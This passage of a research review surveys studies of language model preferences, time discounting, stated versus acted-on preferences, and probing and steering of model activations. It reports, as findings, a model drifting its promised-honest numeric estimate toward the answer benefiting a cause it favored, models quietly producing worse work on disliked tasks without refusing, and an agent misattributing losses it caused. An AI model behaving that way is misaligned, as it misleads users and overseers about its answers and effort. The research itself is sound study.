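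Neutrality between truthfulness and privacy is also sensible, since the right balance depends on the case. Developers often want assistants to avoid taking sides, and offering "it depends" as an option may encourage models to choose it. A choice between $1,000 now and $1,500 in a year needs less clarification, although a careful adviser would still want to know whether the person has urgent bills. *Mind the Gap* doesn't show how often models would stay neutral about money and time, and the discounting experiments mostly didn't offer a neutral option.

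### One ranking or several

If a model's choices form cycles, more than one ranking may be behind them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open models. Each model compared every pair of items in four sets of 50. Two sets called for judgment (which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit), and the other two had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life).

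The researchers first tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the answers, using a stricter form of transitivity. If a model picks A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 81 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 81 percent of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this rule more than chance would allow. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

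This result is a problem for the simplest noisy rankings, in which every item has the same amount of noise, but not necessarily for the model Mazeika and colleagues used, which gives each outcome its own spread. An outcome with a very large spread can break the stricter rule. For example, suppose μ is 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, while σ is 0.1 for A and B but 3 for C. The model then predicts that A will be chosen over B more than 99 percent of the time and B over C 51 percent of the time, but A over C only 58 percent of the time.

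Cycles in the majority choices are harder to explain away. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No Thurstonian model can produce that pattern, whatever spreads it uses.

A model's overall preferences can form a cycle even if every answer follows a consistent ranking. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Voting theorists have known for centuries that majority preferences can form a cycle in this way even when no voter's preferences do. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models resemble an electorate because their training text comes from millions of people with incompatible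 values.

The number of rankings needed to describe each model's choices was estimated with a measure that accounts for how often the model uses each one. The measure is 2 if a model uses two rankings equally often and about 1.4 if it uses one of them 90 percent of the time.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
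| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Mixtures of rankings predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, but a model whose answers fit several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. It took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where values are irrelevant. The model may have used different clues on different occasions, such as how famous a city is or which state it is in. Mixtures also can't fully explain the inconsistency, because one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4's answers on three of the tasks, yet its answers were significantly inconsistent, like those of the other models.

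Nobody seems to have fitted such a mixture to choices about delay, but it would matter for discount rates. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of the time as a patient chooser, who will wait a year for at least $1,100 instead of taking $1,000 now, and otherwise as an impatient chooser, who wants at least $5,000. For any later sum between those two, the model waits 60 percent of the time, so the point where it waits half the time is $1,100, and k is about 0.008 per month. If a small change in wording cut the patient share to 40 percent, that point would jump to $5,000 and k to 0.33, a discount rate 40 times as high, although neither chooser's rankings had changed.

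### An investment with a deadline

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* includes a coherence test specific to time. The researchers asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, the date by which the result would count. Each model received 960 prompts, which combined the sums and horizons with eight descriptions of the situation, two labeling styles and both orders of the options.

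With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so the larger sum is worthless for the stated purpose, however patient the chooser is. The researchers measured a model's coherence by how often it chose the $20,000 in these cases. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

| Horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
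|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the table, were 95 to 100 percent coherent. Qwen3-4B was only 24 percent coherent, and it did worse as the horizon approached ten years. Longer horizons seem to have pushed it toward the long-term option, whether or not the money would arrive in time.

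Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same model, chose the useless option about half the time. It almost always picked whichever option came first, so changing the order left its choice unchanged in at most 6 percent of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that order effects express indifference, because only one option met the deadline. The model more likely failed to work out which one did.

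The researchers doubt that the Claude models reason about the deadline either. These models almost never chose the ten-year option at horizons below ten years and almost always did at ten years. They could be following a fixed rule that anything under ten years is short-term, but a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at ten years, because that is when the larger sum arrives. Moving the payment to year seven and setting the horizon at eight would separate the two explanations, because a model with a ten-year rule would wrongly take the $20,000.

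A model can also pass this test without having a stable preference about time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 100 percent coherent when there was a deadline. Without one, it chose the ten-year option 94 percent of the time when that option came second and 17 percent of the time when it came first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the less capable model, was less coherent with a deadline but more consistent without one, choosing the ten-year option 92 and 100 percent of the time in the two orders. The deadline question has a correct answer, so it mainly tests capability. Only the question without a deadline leaves the choice to the model's preference.

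### What remains of a discount rate

The same prompts allow a check on the discount rates from earlier in that study. On the Kirby questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 per day. At that rate, the two investments should be worth

$20,000 in six months: 20,000 / (1 + 0.0025 × 182) = about $13,700

$100,000 in ten years: 100,000 / (1 + 0.0025 × 3,650) = about $9,900

The model should therefore take the $20,000. The k of 0.018 from titration leads to the same prediction by a wider margin, with a discounted value of $4,700 for the $20,000 and $1,500 for the $100,000. But when the prompt gave no horizon, Qwen3-4B chose the $100,000 about 97 percent of the time. On a hyperbolic curve, that choice requires a k below about 0.0015, which is lower than either measured value.

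This isn't necessarily irrational. The sums were hundreds of times larger than those in the questionnaire, the delay was far longer, and a question about investing may prompt prudent advice. Even so, neither discount rate predicted how the model would answer a different question about time and money.

A discount rate can be a good summary of a model's answers within one kind of test. But GPT-4o looked patient in *EconEvals* and probably much less so in *Utility Engineering*, so any discount rate reported for GPT-4o needs to come with the wording of the question, the size of the sums and the person the model was choosing for. To attribute one rate to the model, researchers would have to find roughly the same rate when they change all three, and no published experiment has shown this for any model. Until then, someone who needs to know how patient a model will be in a particular job should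 measure its choices in that job.

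## Whether stated preferences guide what models do

A model can rank outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting anything else it does. In most preference experiments the model's answer has no consequences, so the result is only a stated preference. A model that has learned to value saving pandas should behave differently when its behavior can save them. Wang and colleagues made models carry out the tasks they chose, but that experiment compared one task with another. A stricter test keeps the task the same and changes only what doing it well will achieve.

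### Prizes for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of various religions or countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. The researchers fitted utilities to these choices with the same Thurstonian method that Mazeika and colleagues used, and the utilities predicted about 94 percent of held-out choices. The models showed some preferences that developers are unlikely to have intended. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online summary of the study, they valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe.

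The models then entered writing contests. One prompt asked for an essay of 250 to 400 words on whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. If the essay won, a sponsor would pay for a project expected to save 60 giant pandas. A second prompt was identical except for the prize. One of the two prizes came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. The other tasks were abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English.

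Three other language models compared the two texts in each of 8,400 pairs without knowing the prizes. The text written for the preferred prize won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6). It should have won well over half the time if preferred prizes improved the work. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The win rate also didn't reliably rise with the gap in utility between the two prizes (slope 0.0040, 95 percent interval −0.0123 to 0.0203).

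This result would mean little if the models couldn't produce better writing or the judges couldn't recognize it, so Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judges for three other comparisons.

| First text | Second text | How often the first text won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize | Less preferred prize | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
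| Harmful cause | No prize | 40.5% |

The plea for effort improved the work reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer and led to more rare words in the essays. None of the text features counted by computer differed reliably between preferred and less preferred prizes.

The harmful causes included research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for these causes. Even after the researchers excluded the refusals, the texts were worse than those written for no prize, so the models also did worse work without refusing.

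### Fake contests and ceilings

One reader of the online summary objected that the models could probably tell the contest was fake, so they would have no reason to try harder for the pandas. The reply was that the harmful causes did affect the writing in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

The first half of that reply is weaker than it seems, because training may have taught models to hold back whenever a request involves biological weapons, whether or not they believe anyone will fund the weapons. The results with harmful causes would then show that the models took the prize into account, but not that they believed it was real. The second half is better evidence, though a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its answer.

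The preferred prizes didn't improve the models' writing, even though the models could write better. Zhou and Ackerman compared these prizes with the ordinary prompt from the effort test, which offered funding for a children's hospital. The prizes won 48.6 percent of the time, while the plea for effort easily beat the same prompt.

A subtler version of the objection is that post-training rewards good writing on every subject, so it may teach models to respond to instructions about quality but not to reasons for wanting it. A preference could then exist without affecting effort. The experiment can't test this because all seven models had been through post-training. It also provides little evidence about other kinds of work. The researchers chose writing because even a strong plea for effort made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding.

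The writing did not improve with the utility of the prize, even in comparisons with contests that had no prize, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no detectable difference. Comparing only one prize with another could have hidden an effect, because most of the less preferred prizes were also good things and a conscientious writer might do their best for any of them.

The evidence against a large effect is therefore strong, at least for these models and tasks. A small effect is still possible, since a true win rate of 53 percent would fit the data. Zhou and Ackerman also conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Evidence about effort is not enough to support that conclusion, because a preference can also affect users by changing the content of an answer.

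### Advice, accuracy and persistence

Models' advice closely follows their stated preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models rank 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to give to. The rankings implied by this advice correlated with the stated rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often when asked for advice about recipients they ranked low.

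These correlations are not very surprising, because asking a model which charity it prefers is almost the same as asking which one to give to. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The correlations still matter, because people act on advice, and a user who asks where to donate can't know how the model ranks charities.

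The models' preferences had no consistent relationship with their accuracy. Slama and colleagues gave five models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. For one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended slightly in the opposite direction, and the other two showed no relationship. On longer tasks involving web research and computer security, the researchers found no differences, but they had too few trials to detect small ones.

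Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training for helpfulness may be strong enough to override the preferences, or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text that appear mainly when someone asks for a ranking. The first explanation is more worrying, because the preferences could then affect performance in a model with weaker helpfulness training. Testing models with different amounts of that training would help show which explanation is right.

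Persistence, one form of effort, does seem to follow stated preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave models a Bitcoin wallet and told them to send a small sum to a named recipient, but the payment tool always returned an error. The number of times a model tried before giving up correlated with how much it said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

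That is the best evidence against a general gap between stated preferences and effort, although the experiment was exploratory. A model's doubts about whether a payment is proper could lower both the rating and the number of attempts. The researchers left out runs in which a model refused, but a model with milder doubts might just stop sooner.

The main experiments asked for answers that should have been unbiased. In one, a user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model started at 54 million, repeatedly promised an honest answer, and moved through 48 and 41 million before settling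 on 36 million.

In another experiment, friends who couldn't agree on a day out asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5's picks correlated at about 0.8 with its ratings of the activities. When it had a coin-flipping tool, the correlation almost disappeared.

Preferences may have mattered here because the model could see exactly which number would help the good cause and which activity it liked better. In the writing contests, no particular sentence about bike lanes would secure a prize that helped pandas. Preferences may influence which answer a model chooses without motivating it to do better work. Researchers could test this by offering the same prizes for the best essay and for an estimate above a threshold.

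Models may not act on their stated preferences even when they directly control the outcome. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered separate questions about their preferences and played strategic games. Their answers suggested more concern for other people and the environment than their moves did, and they favored their own payoff more strongly in the games than those answers predicted.

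### Threats in a game and values in a questionnaire

Two other studies mostly compare one kind of answer with another, though they are often cited as evidence that models don't act on their values. In *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, there was no penalty, and choosing 2 earned the model free time.

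A model that cares about being deleted should give up the extra point once the threat is serious enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this when the severity of deletion passed about 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the point at almost any risk of deletion but ignored the other penalties. Mikaelson and colleagues classified only five of the 48 combinations of model and outcome (10.4 percent) as coherent trade-offs and found no trade-off in 26 (54.2 percent).

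The first figure is low partly because the criteria were strict. A model's choices counted as coherent only if they changed in a single direction as the severity rose, and with 50 answers per level, random variation could break that pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices about restrictions on its capabilities went from one extreme to the other, but the researchers classified the trade-off as weak because the change was irregular.

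The second figure is ambiguous because the prompt gave the model the goal of maximizing points. A model that always picks 3 may be indifferent to shutdown, or it may be following its instructions. It may also recognize that a game played through a text prompt can't shut it down.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared answers to a standard questionnaire about values with choices in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. Each situation offered four possible actions, each representing a different value, such as security or benevolence. The scores from the two tests correlated at only about 0.3 for ten models and about 0.4 for 47 people, so people also show a gap between their stated values and their choices.

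The researchers call the values in the second test "enacted", but the models only picked an action from a list. The low correlation may also reflect how good each action is as advice. In one situation, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new partner. One option is to insist on being consulted about all future plans, and another is to propose a meeting. Someone can value authority highly and still think proposing a meeting is better advice.

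The human results support this reading. Individual people's choices differed greatly, but their average correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. The simplest explanation is that some of the actions were widely recognizable as sensible, whatever value they represented.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Experiments on delay can require a model to keep waiting over many turns rather than give a single answer. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. An AI agent could take one point at any minute or receive two points if it waited about 20 minutes. Each "minute" was one turn of the conversation, and the prompt included the time elapsed.

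In tests of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent waited to the end in 75.9 percent of 19,200 runs. Most prompts gave the agent an age and a level of craving for sweets, and these personas had by far the largest effects. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for a child as for an adult. If an adult had a 0.1 percent chance of eating in a given minute, a child in the same situation would have about a 6 percent chance. The odds for agents neutral about sweets were about 3 percent of the odds for agents that craved them.

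When the researchers removed both the age and the craving, nearly every agent waited. The 75.9 percent figure therefore depends mostly on which personas they chose, and a study with more child personas would have reported a lower one. The other conditions mattered much less. Requiring the agent to question itself before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42 percent, and keeping it from seeing what other agents did lowered them by 22 percent.

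Near-universal waiting doesn't show that the model is patient either, because the reward for waiting was so generous. On a hyperbolic curve, two points in 20 minutes are worth more than one point now whenever

2 / (1 + 20k) > 1

which holds for any k below 0.05 per minute, or 72 per day. The most impatient threshold on the Kirby questionnaire is 0.25 per day. Someone could fail every question on that test and still wait for the second marshmallow.

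The timing of the failures is more informative. About half of the agents that ate did so at their first decision, as an extremely impatient chooser would. The rest waited, then gave in. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting at a fixed rate predicts this, because the remaining wait gets shorter every minute while the reward stays the same. An agent willing to wait 20 minutes should be even more willing to wait ten. The later failures look more like random variation or an agent acting out a child's loss of self-control.

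### Delayed costs in a simulated business

In a longer simulation, models' behavior looks much more short-sighted. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, in which a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the model has to rely on business records and its own notes. It can order from suppliers and decide whether to protect its six restaurant and catering customers against short deliveries by buying the missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

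In most versions of the simulation, customers who receive too little gradually order less. If a customer's deliveries are 10 percent short for three weeks, the business loses two-thirds of that customer's orders. The loss appears well after the decision that caused it, and a buyer can easily mistake it for weak demand.

Only three of 16 models earned more on average than a simple, fixed buying rule. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely in 323 simulated quarters with customers who reacted to short deliveries. In 21.4 percent of those quarters, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. In 3.7 percent, it wrote this and also protected all six customers within three mornings. Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand for falling orders on day 33 of one run and didn't turn on protection until day 71. Grok 4.7 identified the real cause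 in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days.

The 3.7 percent figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a model that protects its customers from the start has less to notice and nothing to change. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had protected all its customers and GPT-6 Astra had protected about 94 percent of its customers' product orders. But the models also failed to follow their own plans in simpler matters. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60 percent of the forecast amount. GPT-6 Astra once noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven straight days, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

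Because the simulation can restart from any morning, the researchers could test whether the models' plans were good. They took 50 cases in which a model's notes called for more stock and replayed them with the extra orders added. The result improved by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales over the quarter, so the models had often planned profitable orders and then not placed them.

### Neglecting a cost and discounting it

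It is tempting to describe these buyers as impatient, but a chooser who discounts a cost still takes it into account. Suppose that protecting a customer costs $100 today and preserves $300 of profit in 21 days. A buyer with a hyperbolic discount rate of 0.057 per day, the steepest median in the titration results for Qwen3-8B, would value that profit now at

300 / (1 + 0.057 × 21) = about $137

and would still pay the $100. Refusing would take a rate above 0.095 per day. The actual costs in SMB Bench vary, but a buyer with a moderate discount rate has every reason to prevent the loss of two-thirds of a customer's orders.

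The failure to restock broccoli is even harder to explain by discounting. An empty shelf loses sales the same day, so even a buyer who cared only about this week would have restocked.

There are at least two other explanations. A model may give the later losses no weight because it hasn't linked them to its short deliveries. Or it may identify the problem but fail to apply its conclusion to the next order, perhaps because each morning begins with a new conversation and dozens of other decisions. Changing the simulation could distinguish these explanations from discounting.

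| Change to the simulation | If the model discounts the cost | If it doesn't see the connection | If it fails to follow through |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the later cost and its date | Little change | It acts | Little change |
| Make the stated cost much larger | It acts once the cost is large enough | It acts even when the cost is modest | Little change |
| Move the stated cost to the next day | It acts more often | Little further change | Little change |
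| Carry out the model's own notes automatically | Little change | Little change | Results improve |

Researchers should tell the model the cost before varying the delay. A longer delay makes the connection between a choice and its cost harder to discover, so a model that doesn't discount at all could look more impatient. Once the model knows the cost, an effect of delay is better evidence of discounting. If the smallest cost that changes its decision also grows with the delay along a regular curve, researchers could estimate a discount rate from its behavior.

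Bansal and colleagues did not run these comparisons, but their attempt to train a better buyer points toward problems with follow-through. They trained Qwen3.8-27B by having it continue quarters that other models had started and rewarding it for finishing with a higher profit. They then compared it with the untrained version on a new business, instructing both to protect every customer from the first day. Training reduced how often the model withdrew protection from 5.8 to 1.0 times per quarter. The point that empty shelves hide lost demand appeared in the model's reasoning about equally often without training (84.7 percent of the time) and with it (85.6 percent).

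The recognition score concerns a different problem from losing customers, so the comparison isn't perfect. Profit rose by an estimated $1,489 per quarter, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain may be due to chance.

The untrained model's worst quarter shows that mistaken beliefs also affect what models do. After an onion delivery fell short, the customer placed one normal order, and the model wrongly concluded that protection wasn't worth the price. Over two days, it issued 31 commands to withdraw the protection. The resulting shortages cost the business an estimated $4,177 in future orders. A perfectly patient buyer with the same mistaken belief would have made the same decision.

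## How time preference is represented and altered inside a model

Researchers often can't tell from a model's choices alone whether it treats the later payment as less likely to arrive or prefers to have money sooner. If the model's weights are public, they can also examine and alter the calculations that produce its answers.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. At every layer, the token has a list of numbers, called activations, that holds what the model has computed about the text so far. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* examines in most detail, has 36 layers, with 2,560 activations per token at each layer. Each layer updates the list first with attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then with a feed-forward network,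 which processes each token separately.

A linear probe is a simple formula for reading information from activations:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the activations. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for, for example, long-term answers and low for short-term ones. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of answer. This evidence is only correlational, because the model may never use that information.

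Activation patching tests whether a component of the model causally affects its answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes. Suppose the log-odds of the long-term option are +2 on one prompt and −2 on the other. If copying a component's activations from the second run into the first lowers the log-odds from +2 to 0, that component accounts for half the difference. Patching is slow, so researchers often begin with gradient attribution, which estimates each component's effect without changing any activations.

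Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, to the activations while the model works:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Here α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers the opposite way. If the answers change, the vector caused the change. But this doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction when no one is steering it.

### Layers 17 to 35

In the Qwen3-4B study, researchers trained probes on pairs of answers such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development", which suggest short-term and long-term outlooks without mentioning time. The best probe, at layer 26, classified 99.2 percent of new answers correctly and scored above 95 percent on answers with explicit dates. However, accuracy was already about 80 percent at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so much of the distinction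 can be detected from vocabulary alone.

The patching used 71 pairs of prompts about investments, most of which stated a deadline. Replacing the attention output of layer 24 removed about 56 percent of the difference between the two answers, more than replacing any other component. Attention at layer 21 and the feed-forward networks at layers 35 and 31 had the next largest effects.

Two gradient analyses also point to layers 17 to 35, bringing the number of methods that do so to four. That range covers 19 of the 36 layers, so the agreement is not very precise. In one of the gradient analyses, even the highest-scoring component carried less than about 1 percent of the total. The evidence for attention at layer 24 is stronger, because patching and both gradient analyses identified it, across two quite different kinds of prompt.

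In a further patching test, the model classified a goal as short-term or long-term instead of choosing between options. The goals included cooking a warm dinner for the family and becoming a top chef in the city. Attention at layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention layer. This layer may help the model judge how far away something is in time, or it may help the model settle on one of two answers. *Temporal Preference Concepts* does not establish which.

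The same region also holds information unrelated to time. The researchers gave the same model chains of arithmetic, some with deliberate mistakes, and trained probes to detect whether a mistake had occurred so far. These probes were about 95 percent accurate across much of layers 19 to 31. Middle and late layers probably hold many kinds of information about a text, so decoding time from them is weak evidence that they are specialized for it. Evidence that time is represented in a particular location has to come from patching.

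### From a deadline to a choice

The researchers recorded the model's activations on 4,588 investment prompts to see how it represents different deadlines, or time horizons. The horizons ranged from one second to five centuries, and some prompts gave none. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, showed the horizons in clusters ordered from seconds to centuries. Short horizons were at one end of the scale at some tokens in the prompt and at the opposite end at others.

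The ordering of time horizons settled where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Four tokens mark this boundary: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". At the closing marker, the horizons are in order, but prompts that lead to long-term and short-term choices overlap. By the word "assistant", those prompts form two separate groups. The researchers conclude that, over these tokens, attention turns a continuous scale of time into a two-way choice.

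Part of that separation can't be a decision, though, because the two groups are already separate in the early layers at the word "assistant". An early layer can draw only on the early processing of previous tokens, so it can't contain the result of a calculation in layers 18 to 24, where the researchers place the change. The early separation must come from something in the prompt that predicts the choice, such as the deadline.

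Prompts without a deadline show the model's own preference more clearly, but only ten of the 71 patching pairs had no deadline in either prompt. In those ten, the feed-forward networks had little effect, and attention had its effect mainly at layers 21 and 22. Much of the computation at layers 31 to 35 may therefore process the deadline and have little to do with how the model values delay.

### Steering toward the long or short term

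The same researchers turned the layer-26 probe into a steering vector and added it at various layers. Adding it at layer 22 with a strength of 50 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4. If both answers had started out equally likely, this would raise the long-term answer's chance from 50 to 77 percent.

Steering also changed longer responses. When asked what a team facing a major challenge should focus on, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered toward the long term, and stressed urgency and knowing the deadline when steered toward the short term. At a steering strength of 60, the text became incoherent.

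Although the vector came from layer 26, it worked better at layer 22. At a strength of 20, it raised the odds of the long-term answer by about 66 percent at layer 22 but only 26 percent at layer 26. This is probably because the information is complete and easy to read by layer 26, but the attention layers that matter most, 21 and 24, have already run. A change at layers 19 to 22 comes early enough to affect the later layers' computations.

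These tests mostly concerned plans and priorities, so they don't show whether steering changes how a model trades money against delay. Mráz and Shenk (2026) tested this on the larger Qwen3-32B in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They averaged the model's activations over long-term answers, subtracted the average over short-term answers and used the difference as the steering vector. They then had a user ask the model whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. The table shows the results of their strongest steering at layer 40, with indifference points averaged over the twelve delays.

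| Steering | Later sum worth as much as $100 now | Share of answers favoring the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | $834 | 36% |
| None | $267 | 55% |
| Toward the long term | $112 | 80% |

A random vector of the same length had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. Most of the change came at long delays, as one would expect if steering altered the discount rate. On a hyperbolic curve, tripling k from 0.001 to 0.003 per day barely changes the sum tomorrow that is worth $100 today, but raises the equivalent sum in ten years from $465 to $1,195. This pattern is not decisive, because a general push toward "now" would also have most of its effect at long delays, since the larger sum is an easy choice at short ones.

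Mráz and Shenk warn that their vector may capture more than time. Long-term answers also tend to be more abstract, more strategic and less urgent. Moderate long-term steering improved the model's travel itineraries on a test of common sense, so the vector affects more than choices about money. The strongest steering was also a large intervention, reaching nearly 70 percent of the usual size of the activations. Because the prompts asked for advice, steering may have changed only what the model recommends.

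Average results can also hide failures on individual questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 sets of two-option questions, including choices between immediate and delayed rewards. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviors.

The steering vector is the average difference in activations between pairs of contrasting answers. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. If they scatter, their average may represent very few of them. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behavior. This is a plausible problem for time, because Qwen3-4B's representations of time horizons lie along a curve. Braun also found that different styles of training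 prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Finding a vector that changes patience therefore doesn't identify a unique "patience direction" in the model.

### Probes for what a model prefers

Some researchers have looked for a representation of preference in general. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a model's choices, then trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations on a description of it. The probes were more accurate in larger models. But a probe might succeed by using information about what the outcome is, not how the model values it. A model that understands "an asteroid devastates the Earth" has the information needed to predict a low utility, whether or not it represents the outcome as bad.

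Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, designed tests to distinguish a descriptive representation (ice cream is cold) from an evaluative one (ice cream is good). An evaluative representation should predict what the model prefers, change when its preference changes, and affect its choices.

Researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to the choices and trained a probe on 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of text did worse.

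The most informative test used an "evil" persona. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each and supplied responses that fulfilled both. Under Gemma's default persona, the probe scored the harmful responses 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text-encoder probe, whose input also included the persona prompt, still scored the harmful responses lower, so a general reading of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal.

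Steering worked unusually well in Gemma. The researchers added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As the strength went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1 to 99 percent. As in Qwen3-4B, the best layer for steering (23) came before the best layer for reading (32). The direction came from the default persona but also controlled choices under six others.

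The results are weaker outside Gemma. The same steering methods didn't produce a comparable effect in Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe trained on that model's default persona also failed to predict the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Prompted personas in Gemma may share a representation of preference that doesn't extend to larger models or to personas created by further training.

### A value, or an understanding of the question

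A model has to represent a deadline to answer a question about it, even if it has no preference about delay. Finding a representation of time horizon is therefore evidence that the model understands time horizons. To show that the representation is part of a value, researchers would need evidence closer to what Gilg and colleagues found for tasks.

| Test | Choices between tasks | Choices about time |
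|---|---|---|
| Activations predict the choice | Yes, in Gemma and Qwen-3.5 | Yes, in Qwen3-4B, but the deadline may explain it |
| The signal changes with the preference while the options stay the same | Yes, under the evil persona | No direct test |
| Steering changes the choice | Yes in Gemma, but not comparably in Qwen-3.5 | Yes, in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B |

The probes in *Temporal Preference Concepts* read answers that the researchers supplied, so their 99.2 percent accuracy shows that the model distinguishes short-term from long-term answers, but not which kind it favors. The choices made under a deadline don't show this either, because a deadline can determine the answer regardless of what the model prefers.

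Mráz and Shenk provide the best evidence of a link to preference, because they derived their steering vector from answers about plans and it still shifted indifference points in choices about money. But steering may work much like adding "think about the long term" to the prompt. They didn't compare it with such an instruction, which can change a model's choices without showing what the model preferred before.

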